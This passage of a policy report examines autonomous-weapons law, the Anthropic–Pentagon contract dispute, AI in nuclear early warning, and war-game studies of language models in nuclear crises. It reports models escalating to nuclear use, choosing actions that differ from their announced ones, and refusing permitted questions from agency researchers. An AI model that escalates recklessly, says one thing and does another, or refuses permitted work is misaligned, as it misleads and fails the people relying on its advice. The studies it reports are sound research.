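The argument is much weaker where states accept the same rule but interpret it differently. The ICRC and Sari, for example, disagree about whether operators must finish verifying a target before launch. Since each army reviews its own weapons, one could approve the drone in the town while another rejected it, and each would believe it had followed the law. Existing law doesn't address the dignity objection, since it allows an army to kill enemy soldiers with any lawful weapon.

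The ban on blinding lasers is a useful precedent for banning autonomous weapons that target people. The law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether permanently blinding a soldier counted. In 1995 the CCW's parties settled the matter by banning lasers designed to blind, before any army had used them widely. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could end a similar disagreement, but would be harder to get because armies want these weapons much more than they wanted blinding lasers.

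Opponents of a new treaty are right that one repeating existing principles would achieve little. But that is an argument against the kind of text they have been pushing for in Geneva, which would mostly "clarify" or "codify" present law, and not against specific limits on targets, areas and times.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states that want legal rules must now look elsewhere. Governments tired of consensus did this when they negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions among themselves. States could also use the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted the text a few days later by a large majority.

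In 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, policymakers have also paid growing attention to military AI more broadly since 2023. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American fear of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

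Leaving the CCW would let supporters quickly write a clear text that prohibits targeting people. But Russia and the United States, whose weapons are among those that matter most, would almost certainly stay out. Neither has joined the mine ban, which still changed behaviour, partly because manufacturers lost customers and even some outsiders cut back their use. But five of its members on or near Russia's border, including Finland and Poland, announced in 2025 that they were leaving. A government that feels threatened may well leave a ban on autonomous weapons too, especially if its enemy never joined.

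Supporters can delay the choice and take part in the CCW's two years of work while drafting their own treaty. The prospect of a stricter text elsewhere might make the opponents more flexible. If supporters wait until 2028, however, armies will have bought more of the weapons and will be less willing to give them up.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over a Pentagon contract also raised the question of whether existing law is enough. American defence and intelligence agencies were already using Anthropic's Claude when the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed many military uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

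That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause for all the department's AI contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

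Anthropic's main argument about weapons, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made to officials, was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier. The restriction on such use existed only in writing, since Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a forbidden use.

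Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Three days later he publicly accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). The pro-Trump think tank AFPI defends his position on democratic grounds, arguing that officials accountable to voters should set the terms of war, rather than profit-seeking companies. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse a task mid-operation and that people could die as a result.

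According to the radio station WFMD, the department's spokesman also said it did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement". Read literally, this excludes almost no autonomous weapons, because a person activates every one. The clause the department wanted, "any lawful use", would include autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 allows them with approval and no American statute bans them. The spokesman may have described the department's plans accurately, but the clause would let it change them without Anthropic's consent.

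It would be odd for a software company's terms of service to settle how a country fights, and Anthropic could rewrite them as easily as the Pentagon can rewrite its directive. But a manufacturer that thinks its product will fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task. Rosen argues that companies restrict use by contract because lawmakers have left gaps, and that contracts can't replace proper rules. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful" clause on 27 February, reportedly along with a ban on using its models to direct fully autonomous weapons. The contract isn't public, but if it includes that ban, the Pentagon gave OpenAI part of what it had refused Anthropic.

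Hegseth had threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or to invoke a law that would force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon could instead have stopped buying from the company. Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

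Anthropic won almost everything in California. On 27 August the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She found no real evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings could stand. The law in the California case required a hostile motive, but the majority in Washington held that the law in its own case required only that Claude might fail when the military needed it. As evidence, the majority cited Claude's refusals to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and a claim by Anthropic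 that a possible operation would break its terms. The California court had treated the refusals as a minor problem because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief, warning that companies will stop setting safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case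 raises no question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The full court does not appear to have answered by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

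## How AI enters nuclear command and control

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate" human judgment, but its nuclear policy has been firmer. In 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, as Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. "Informing" covers a lot, because a president depends on satellites, radars, computers and officers to learn that missiles are coming. AI could therefore change what a president believes without having the authority to launch anything.

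### From a satellite to a missile crew

The first warning of a missile attack usually comes from a satellite, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Software estimates where the missile came from and where it is heading, and ground radars pick it up some minutes later. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the signals show a real attack. If they think so, senior commanders contact the head of state and set out the options. If the leader orders a launch, staff confirm that the order is genuine and send it to crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby, so a leader who wants to fire back before it lands has only minutes to decide.

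In a chapter of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), the UN disarmament researcher John Borrie compares nuclear command and control to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and early warning, and the other is everything that follows a decision to launch. Both are often highly automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision-making, which people still do, as far as outsiders know. Borrie worries that software will take over more and more of the assessment, until a warning leads straight to a response.

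According to Shanahan's summary, American doctrine gives nuclear command and control five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. The first three happen every day in peacetime, and the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems that support nuclear command. So "AI in nuclear command and control" could mean anything from a program that schedules maintenance to one that advises a president to launch nuclear weapons.

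### Where software already does the work

In the 1950s and 1960s, American and Soviet engineers began automating attack warning and the transmission of launch orders, using programs that followed fixed rules. In 1963 the United States introduced a computer system to help transmit launch orders, and it still used floppy disks in 2016. The American emergency message system automatically sends a launch order to commanders in the field, but only after a person activates it.

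Machine learning seems to be entering nuclear command and control first through early warning. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated, with software that tracks possible missiles and operators who interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for AI that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss.

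The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to bring AI into nuclear command and control. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although efforts continued to protect nuclear command systems from hackers. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, has mentioned AI alongside new nuclear weapons and communications, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*.

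A year after Shanahan saw no sign of plans to put AI directly into nuclear command, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) reported that AI was already entering parts of "the nuclear enterprise". This conflicts with Shanahan's statement less than it seems to, because the article includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. The missile-tracking software is harder to reconcile with his statement, since monitoring the situation is one of his five functions.

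Outsiders know much less about the other eight nuclear-armed states. Governments keep their warning and command systems secret, so the public can't tell whether Russian or Chinese warning software uses machine learning, how often any country's system raises false alarms, or how clearly the screens show that an assessment is uncertain.

### Three false alarms

Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms without AI. In November 1979 someone at the North American air defence command loaded a training tape by mistake, and the computers reported a nuclear attack. Staff checked the radars separately and found nothing. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar caused another false alarm. By Borrie's account, officers telephoned President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, and soon called back to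 say 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell the president when a third call reported that the alarm was false.

The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with so few, since they had to expect massive retaliation. He reported a malfunction. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as missile exhaust.

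People disagree about how close this came to war. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. When Petrov received an award at the UN's headquarters in 2006, Russia's mission there replied that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch decision required confirmation from several systems, such as ground radars. The mission had an interest in making Soviet procedures look safe, but Petrov's superiors would have had the same chance as he did to doubt the report. But Borrie writes that the Soviet system did not always have a second type of sensor to check against. The Soviet Union had also shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and its leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack. If Petrov had trusted the warning, the next few minutes would probably have been very dangerous, but nobody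 can show that war would have followed.

Petrov's reasoning also worked partly by luck. He knew that an attack with only five missiles made no sense, which no sensor could have detected. But the American screens in 1980 showed 2,200 missiles, roughly what an all-out attack would look like, so an officer who reasoned as Petrov did would have found that alarm more convincing. A second set of sensors is a more dependable safeguard than an officer's judgment of what the enemy would do.

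### Perimeter

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation. Their engineers responded with a system to make sure that retaliation would happen anyway. In Borrie's account, it came into service in 1985 and could work like this:

1. In a crisis, the leaders send a preliminary command that switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shocks in the ground, radiation and changes in air pressure.
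3. If the sensors find them, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the leaders.
4. If it can't, it gives the authority to launch to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers decide to launch, they fire rockets that broadcast the order by radio to missile silos, submarines and bombers.

Borrie calls the whole Soviet system Dead Hand and uses "Perimeter" only for the rockets, while Horowitz and others use "Perimeter" for the whole system. Horowitz notes that people disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By some accounts, it is still operating.

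The most important uncertainty is how much the duty officers would decide for themselves. Borrie counts the system as semi-automated because a person had to launch the rockets. But the officers would have drilled the same checklist many times, their leaders would have authorised the launch in advance, and every condition on the list would have been met. Most people in that position would probably launch, as they had trained to do.

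Perimeter could have made war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether an alarm is false. It also reacted to nuclear explosions rather than to reports of a launch, so the reflection that caused the false satellite alarm in 1983 would not have set it off. But one accidental explosion and a broken communications link might have registered as the start of a war. Soviet leaders also kept the system secret, so it could not deter anyone. The United States had similar radio rockets but never connected them to such a system, for fear of an accident.

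Perimeter used simple if–then rules, and Borrie compares it to an automatic telephone exchange. AI adds to the old dangers in several ways, most directly by changing what the warning system reports.

### False warning

Software that recognises missile launches has to learn from examples. Missile tests and satellite launches provide plenty of real ones, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack to record. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks. A simulation contains only what its designers thought of, so Soviet engineers who did not foresee the reflection of 1983 would not have included it in one.

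An enemy or a third country might also try to fool the software. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, described inputs designed to make a trained program give the wrong answer, and noted that researchers had found no robust defence. A government that trusted its software might employ fewer watch officers, or the officers it kept might stop questioning the software, as students and pilots did in the experiments on automation bias.

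AI could instead reduce false alarms. A program could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles. It could also look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor, and might have caught the faulty chip in 1980. If armed forces are as cautious as Horowitz expects, they have no obvious reason to remove people from early warning. He also sees a danger in trusting good software too little. Officers might ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false.

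Once the software has recognised a launch, deciding whether it is an attack takes other knowledge. A missile launched from a test site on the day of an announced test looks the same on an infrared sensor as the first shot of a war, and Agahi doubts that AI systems understand the political and military background well enough to tell the difference.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a very good warning system can be wrong most of the times it sounds an alarm. A hypothetical system might detect 99 per cent of attacks and raise a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. On a quiet day, the chance of an attack might be one in 10 million. Over 10 million such days there would be about one attack and 100 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be only about 1 per cent.

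In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack that day, *d* the share of attacks that the system detects, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack, then

chance that an alarm is real = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

During a crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in 1,000. An alarm from the same system would then be real 99 per cent of the time. But a crisis can also cause more false alarms, because both sides move their forces, conventional missiles may be flying, and operators may lower the detection threshold for fear of missing an attack. If false alarms occur on one day in 100, an alarm is real only 9 per cent of the time.

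| | Chance of attack that day | Chance of false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | About 1% |
| Crisis, false alarms as rare as before | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| Crisis, false alarms more common | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

An officer who relied on the peacetime record could therefore be 99 per cent sure of an attack when the real chance was 9 per cent. To avoid this mistake, the officer would need to know how often the system raises false alarms in a crisis, and there is very little data on that. To be 95 per cent confident that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 days, engineers would have to observe it for about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without a false alarm. Showing with the same confidence that it raises false alarms on fewer than one crisis day in 100 would take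 about 300 crisis days without a false alarm, and the Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. Crises also differ, and the old record may no longer apply after a major software update.

Engineers can run a million simulated crises overnight to learn how the software handles the causes of false alarms they included, but they can't learn from this how often a real crisis will produce a cause they left out. Estimates of the chance of an attack are also guesses. Shanahan notes that armed forces have used nuclear weapons in war only twice, and that governments have seriously considered using them in relatively few crises.

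The best remedy is to have more than one kind of sensor. If satellites and radars each raise a false alarm on one day in 100,000, for unrelated reasons, both will do so on the same day only once in 10 billion days. Even on a quiet day, an alarm from both would then be real about 99.9 per cent of the time. But this works only if their false alarms are independent. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a fault in the computer that combines their data, the chance that a joint alarm is real drops to about 9 per cent.

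That matters for plans to use AI to combine satellite and radar data. A combined picture is easier to read and may reveal a pattern that neither source shows alone. But if officers see only the combined assessment, they lose the check that exposed the training tape in 1979. They should be able to look at each source separately, and the software that interprets one should not be trained on data from the other.

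### Less time to decide

AI could leave leaders with less time to think. Horowitz fears that war at machine speed could lead to riskier launch arrangements, such as launch on warning (firing before the incoming missiles land) and authorising lower-ranking commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. He adds that people in a hurry tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgments. They are also more likely to depend on the software's recommendations because they don't have time to check them.

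Faster detection could have the opposite effect. In this hypothetical example, it takes five minutes to send the order and launch, and the leader wants to launch before the first missile lands.

| | Missile from another continent | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time after detection | 25 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Left to decide if assessment takes 6 minutes | 14 minutes | 1 minute |
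| Left to decide if assessment takes 2 minutes | 18 minutes | 5 minutes |

Four extra minutes could make a big difference to a leader who would otherwise have one, but it matters where they come from. If software finds the missile sooner or calculates its path faster, the leader gains time with no drawback. But officers also need time to question a warning, as Petrov did to decide that his screen was wrong. If they save the four minutes by questioning the warning less, the leader has more time to think about a report that is more likely to be false.

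Horowitz also doubts that fast conventional wars would change nuclear decisions much. Nuclear-armed states already plan for losing a conventional war, and a rapid defeat would not necessarily destroy their ability to retaliate. He makes an exception for states whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack meant to stop the conventional forces could also cut off the nuclear ones.

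A leader whose missiles would survive an attack doesn't have to launch within 14 or 18 minutes, and can wait to see whether anything explodes. The danger of a short warning therefore depends partly on whether the country can hide some of its weapons.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A country's fear of losing its hidden missiles depends on how well a rival can track them. Cheap uncrewed vehicles could carry sensors at sea for months. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean programme tried to train software to outperform people at tracking.

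Finding a launcher is still much easier than destroying it. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away by the time a missile with a 15-minute flight arrives. The attacker would have to keep tracking it, send its new position to the missile in flight, and do the same for every other launcher while the defender tried to hide them.

The attacker would also need to destroy almost every launcher. With a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 40 launchers, an attacker would have only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average two would survive. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one survived. Two surviving missiles could destroy two cities, which should be enough to deter most attackers.

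Submarines are harder still to find. In his own chapter, Boulanin sets out the objection that few of the sensors on uncrewed vehicles can detect a deeply submerged submarine, that their range is short, and that missile submarines patrol huge areas. Radio does not travel well under water, so a vehicle that found a submarine might struggle to report it. Sensors could do more in narrow passages that submarines have to use, but Horowitz thinks that deploying enough of them even there would require big advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

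These are strong arguments against the possibility of a perfect first strike, at least for now, but they are less reassuring about the effects of fearing one. Satellites can't observe a rival's algorithms, so a government has to guess how well the rival can track its weapons. Boulanin worries that a state might change its nuclear doctrine, or adopt AI it hasn't properly tested, only because it believes a rival's AI could defeat its ability to retaliate. Countries with few nuclear weapons, such as North Korea, have the most reason to worry.

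American policy gives them some grounds for it. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing American interest in stopping missiles "left of launch", or before they take off, through cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes, for example. One contractor, Rhombus Power, sells the US Air Force software that predicts what an opponent will do. The software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were correct.

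That is 78 per cent, but the figure is a poor guide to how well the software would predict a nuclear launch. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, so a program that predicted none each day would have been right every time. Company officials also say the software helped calm a clash between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation, though it could have looked like it. If that is accurate, surveillance that frightens a rival can also prevent a mistaken attack.

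### Automated launch and uncrewed delivery

A government that doubts its ability to retaliate may be tempted to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union was. Horowitz expects countries confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI, and suggests that Russia, North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States. According to the summary of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command, but Russia does.

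Boulanin points out that states could automate more of the launch process with traditional rules, without AI, and that nuclear-armed states generally seem to agree they should not do it. Leaders also have a selfish reason to refuse, since a machine that can launch without them takes away their control over a decision this important. Several governments have pledged to keep that decision under human control. A fully automatic launch system is therefore probably the least likely of the dangers here, although a government that built one might keep it secret, as Soviet leaders did with Perimeter.

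Uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons are a more realistic possibility. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres, and President Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. Outsiders can't verify how close it is to service. The United States considered letting its new B-21 bomber fly without a crew, but the general in charge of its bombers said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

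Ballistic missiles have no crew either, and nobody can call them back after launch. The lack of a crew matters more if Russia sends Poseidon out before deciding to use it. If Poseidon left only after an order to attack, it would be much like a very slow missile. But if it waited off an enemy's coast for months, it would have to recognise a genuine attack order by itself, deep under water, where messages are hard to receive, with nobody on board to notice if something went wrong.

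An uncrewed underwater vehicle could also stay hidden for much longer than a crewed submarine, which has to come home to rest the crew and take on food. A country with only a few submarines therefore risks having them caught in port. Unlike a missile, a drone in the air can turn back if the crisis ends. Horowitz concludes that such vehicles might make some countries more confident that they could retaliate. But the vehicles would have to be very reliable, and he expects most countries to reject them if they weaken control over the weapons.

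### Errors from outside the nuclear system

Shanahan stresses that the output of conventional programs such as Project Maven can reach leaders unnoticed, a danger that a ban on AI in nuclear command would not remove. A mistake can pass from one system to the next along the way, and he argues that the effects could build up in ways that no existing simulation of the whole system can capture.

In a hypothetical case, image-recognition software on a conventional surveillance drone marks some vehicles at a missile base as fuel trucks preparing for a launch, with 60 per cent confidence. The vehicles are actually snowploughs. An analyst asks a language model to summarise the day's reports, and the summary leaves out the confidence score. A second analyst receives both the summary and the original report and mistakes them for two separate sources. This analyst writes that several sources indicate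 preparations for a launch, and by evening that sentence is in the president's briefing.

The nuclear warning system is unchanged, but the president now thinks an attack is far more likely. Suppose a false alarm comes the next morning. On a quiet day, the president's advisers would have put the chance that it was real at 1 per cent. If the briefing has convinced them that the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, they will put it at 99 per cent. The briefing about the snowploughs has therefore done as much damage as a serious fault in the satellites would.

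Such errors can also begin more easily in conventional systems. Avin and Amadae observe that engineers protect the core of nuclear command carefully, but that equipment on its edges, such as satellites that relay images, gets less scrutiny. They include even the computer networks that bring news to officials in this category. Armed forces use some of this equipment for both conventional and nuclear purposes. An attacker might disable a satellite to win a conventional battle without knowing that it also serves nuclear forces, and the other side might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

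They also admit that it is hard to trace a path from a fault in one of these systems to a nuclear launch. At every step, someone might ask where the information came from. Intelligence agencies made mistakes of this kind before they had AI, and people can mistake one source for two without a language model. Shanahan offers no case in which AI caused a nuclear scare. He argues mainly that software can produce assessments much faster than analysts can check them, and that readers may not realise they are looking at guesses generated by software.

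The closest real example is the outdated record at Minab, which went into Maven uncorrected, although that attack was conventional. A nuclear decision would presumably get far more attention than one target in a list of a thousand, but it might also have to be made in far less time.

Shanahan doesn't want to keep AI out of intelligence altogether, and sees clear value in it for work such as weapon safety. He wants governments to study which conventional systems feed into nuclear decisions, and to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help only if it was specific, because a general label such as "prepared with AI" would soon appear on every page and become meaningless. Someone might have looked at the drone image again if a note had stated that both reports came from it and that the software was 60 per cent confident.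 The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for nuclear systems to have regular independent reviews that take AI into account.

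## What experiments show about AI advice in nuclear crises

No leader is known to have consulted a language model in a nuclear crisis, so researchers use simulated crises instead. In most of these studies, the model plays a national leader and chooses what the country does. Advising a leader is a different task, so drawing conclusions about the risk of a real war from these results requires several further inferences.

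### The first studies, from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran simulations in which the same language model played each of eight imaginary countries. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Each simulation started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and the researchers ran each model ten times from each starting point.

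Each action received an escalation score, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 turns. GPT-3.5 changed the most. With no initial incident, its average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156 per cent (the paper mistakenly gives 256 per cent). GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, but about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, which once justified a strike by saying "We have it! Let's use it."

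The main weakness is that no people played the same game, so we don't know whether they would have been more peaceful. The researchers also gave some countries conflicting goals. And because one model ran all eight countries, if it tended to escalate, each country would have faced seven others with the same tendency.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in an imaginary crisis near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned what to do after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They had 21 actions to choose from in all. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by writing out a discussion among six imaginary experts, and the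 researchers simulated 80 games for each set-up.

The models chose about half of the actions roughly as often as the experts did. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. After a peaceful first move, the human teams made an aggressive second move 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models.

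The discussions were less realistic than the choices. The imaginary experts rarely disagreed, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or all as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. A president who used such a model to hear a range of views would probably hear the same view repeated. The options ran from diplomacy to an invasion and do not seem to have included nuclear weapons, so the study is only indirect evidence about nuclear crises.

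AI companies have long since replaced all of these models, so the figures from both studies are now history.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. The tournament had 21 games across seven scenarios, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each model forecast the other's move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced.

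Eight of the 30 possible actions were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their positions before the crisis. The other 21 ranged from diplomatic protests to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Actions at the nuclear levels carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with an action one to three steps higher.

Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. That count includes two steps at which a country only threatens a strategic strike, so the true figure could be lower, though probably still very high. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of the accident rule, after choosing something less extreme. Some of the paper's footnotes contradict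 the main text and say that GPT-5.2 chose it. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one against a rival model, but in games with a deadline it reached the level of tactical nuclear use every time and won three quarters of them. Payne suggests that safety training had raised GPT-5.2's threshold for escalation without ruling escalation out, though he accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The difference in scenarios may also have contributed. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while in some of those with deadlines the model was told that its government was about to be overthrown or that a nuclear attack was coming. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

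The tournament was also small. Claude never chose full-scale nuclear war in 14 appearances, but a model with a 19 per cent chance of choosing it each time would still have about a one in 20 chance of never choosing it in 14 appearances.

### How a game can produce escalation

In Payne's game, the country that took the more escalatory action on a given turn gained territory, and a country with enough territory won. Threatening the enemy's cities gained much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers behind these rules, but they could see territory change hands after each turn and learn that escalation gained territory. In one scenario, they also read that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that used nuclear weapons in that scenario may have done so because it understood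 how to win the game.

The list of options matters too. Four of the 30 actions used nuclear weapons against the enemy. If two players picked actions at random for 15 turns, which is about the average length of a game, the chance that at least one of them would use a nuclear weapon is

1 − (26/30)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.99.

So a high share of games with nuclear use does not by itself show a preference for nuclear weapons. But random choice can't explain why the models made no concessions in more than 650 choices, because a random player would have made one on about 27 per cent of turns. The scoring might explain it, since a country that conceded lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much.

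Neither a model nor a human player faces real consequences for starting a nuclear war in a game, but humans may find it easier to imagine the deaths. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences, but a model might still have recognised the exercise as a simulation.

To find out which of these effects caused the escalation, researchers would have to change one feature at a time and run each version many times.

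| Change to the game | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Remove phrases such as "decisive nuclear action", and reword the rest in several ways | The wording of the instructions |
| Run the same crisis with and without a deadline | Time pressure |
| Change the number and order of peaceful options | The list of options |
| Make both countries lose if either uses a nuclear weapon | The scoring |
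| Tell the model in some runs that the crisis is real, and in others that it is a game | The absence of real consequences |

Human experts should also play the same game. If they used nuclear weapons as often as the models did, the game would be a more likely cause than the models. Some evidence suggests they wouldn't. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes wargames in which officers, officials and academics could sometimes hack the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. That is far below Payne's 95 per cent, but the two games had different rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

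*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a much more tightly controlled experiment. A model advises the only country with nuclear weapons in a contest over a scarce resource. The researchers wrote the first nine rounds themselves, and in the tenth the model makes a single choice, with options ranging from doing nothing to launching a nuclear strike. Only the language of the prompt varies, so any consistent difference in the model's choices must come from the language. The rest of the title, "Try Asking It in Japanese", indicates that the language can matter. If so, two allied governments that use different languages could get different advice from the same model about the same crisis. But the game leaves out leaders' main reason for restraint, because the enemy can't retaliate with nuclear weapons and a launch wins the game at once.

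Researchers are also testing a wider range of decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

### From playing a leader to advising one

A model playing a leader in a war game has the goal of winning, but a real president would be more likely to consult it as an adviser, asking what the enemy will do if American bombers move closer or what options are left short of war. A model that plays aggressively might answer such questions cautiously or refuse to answer them. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, declined to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, which is partly why the researchers used a game.

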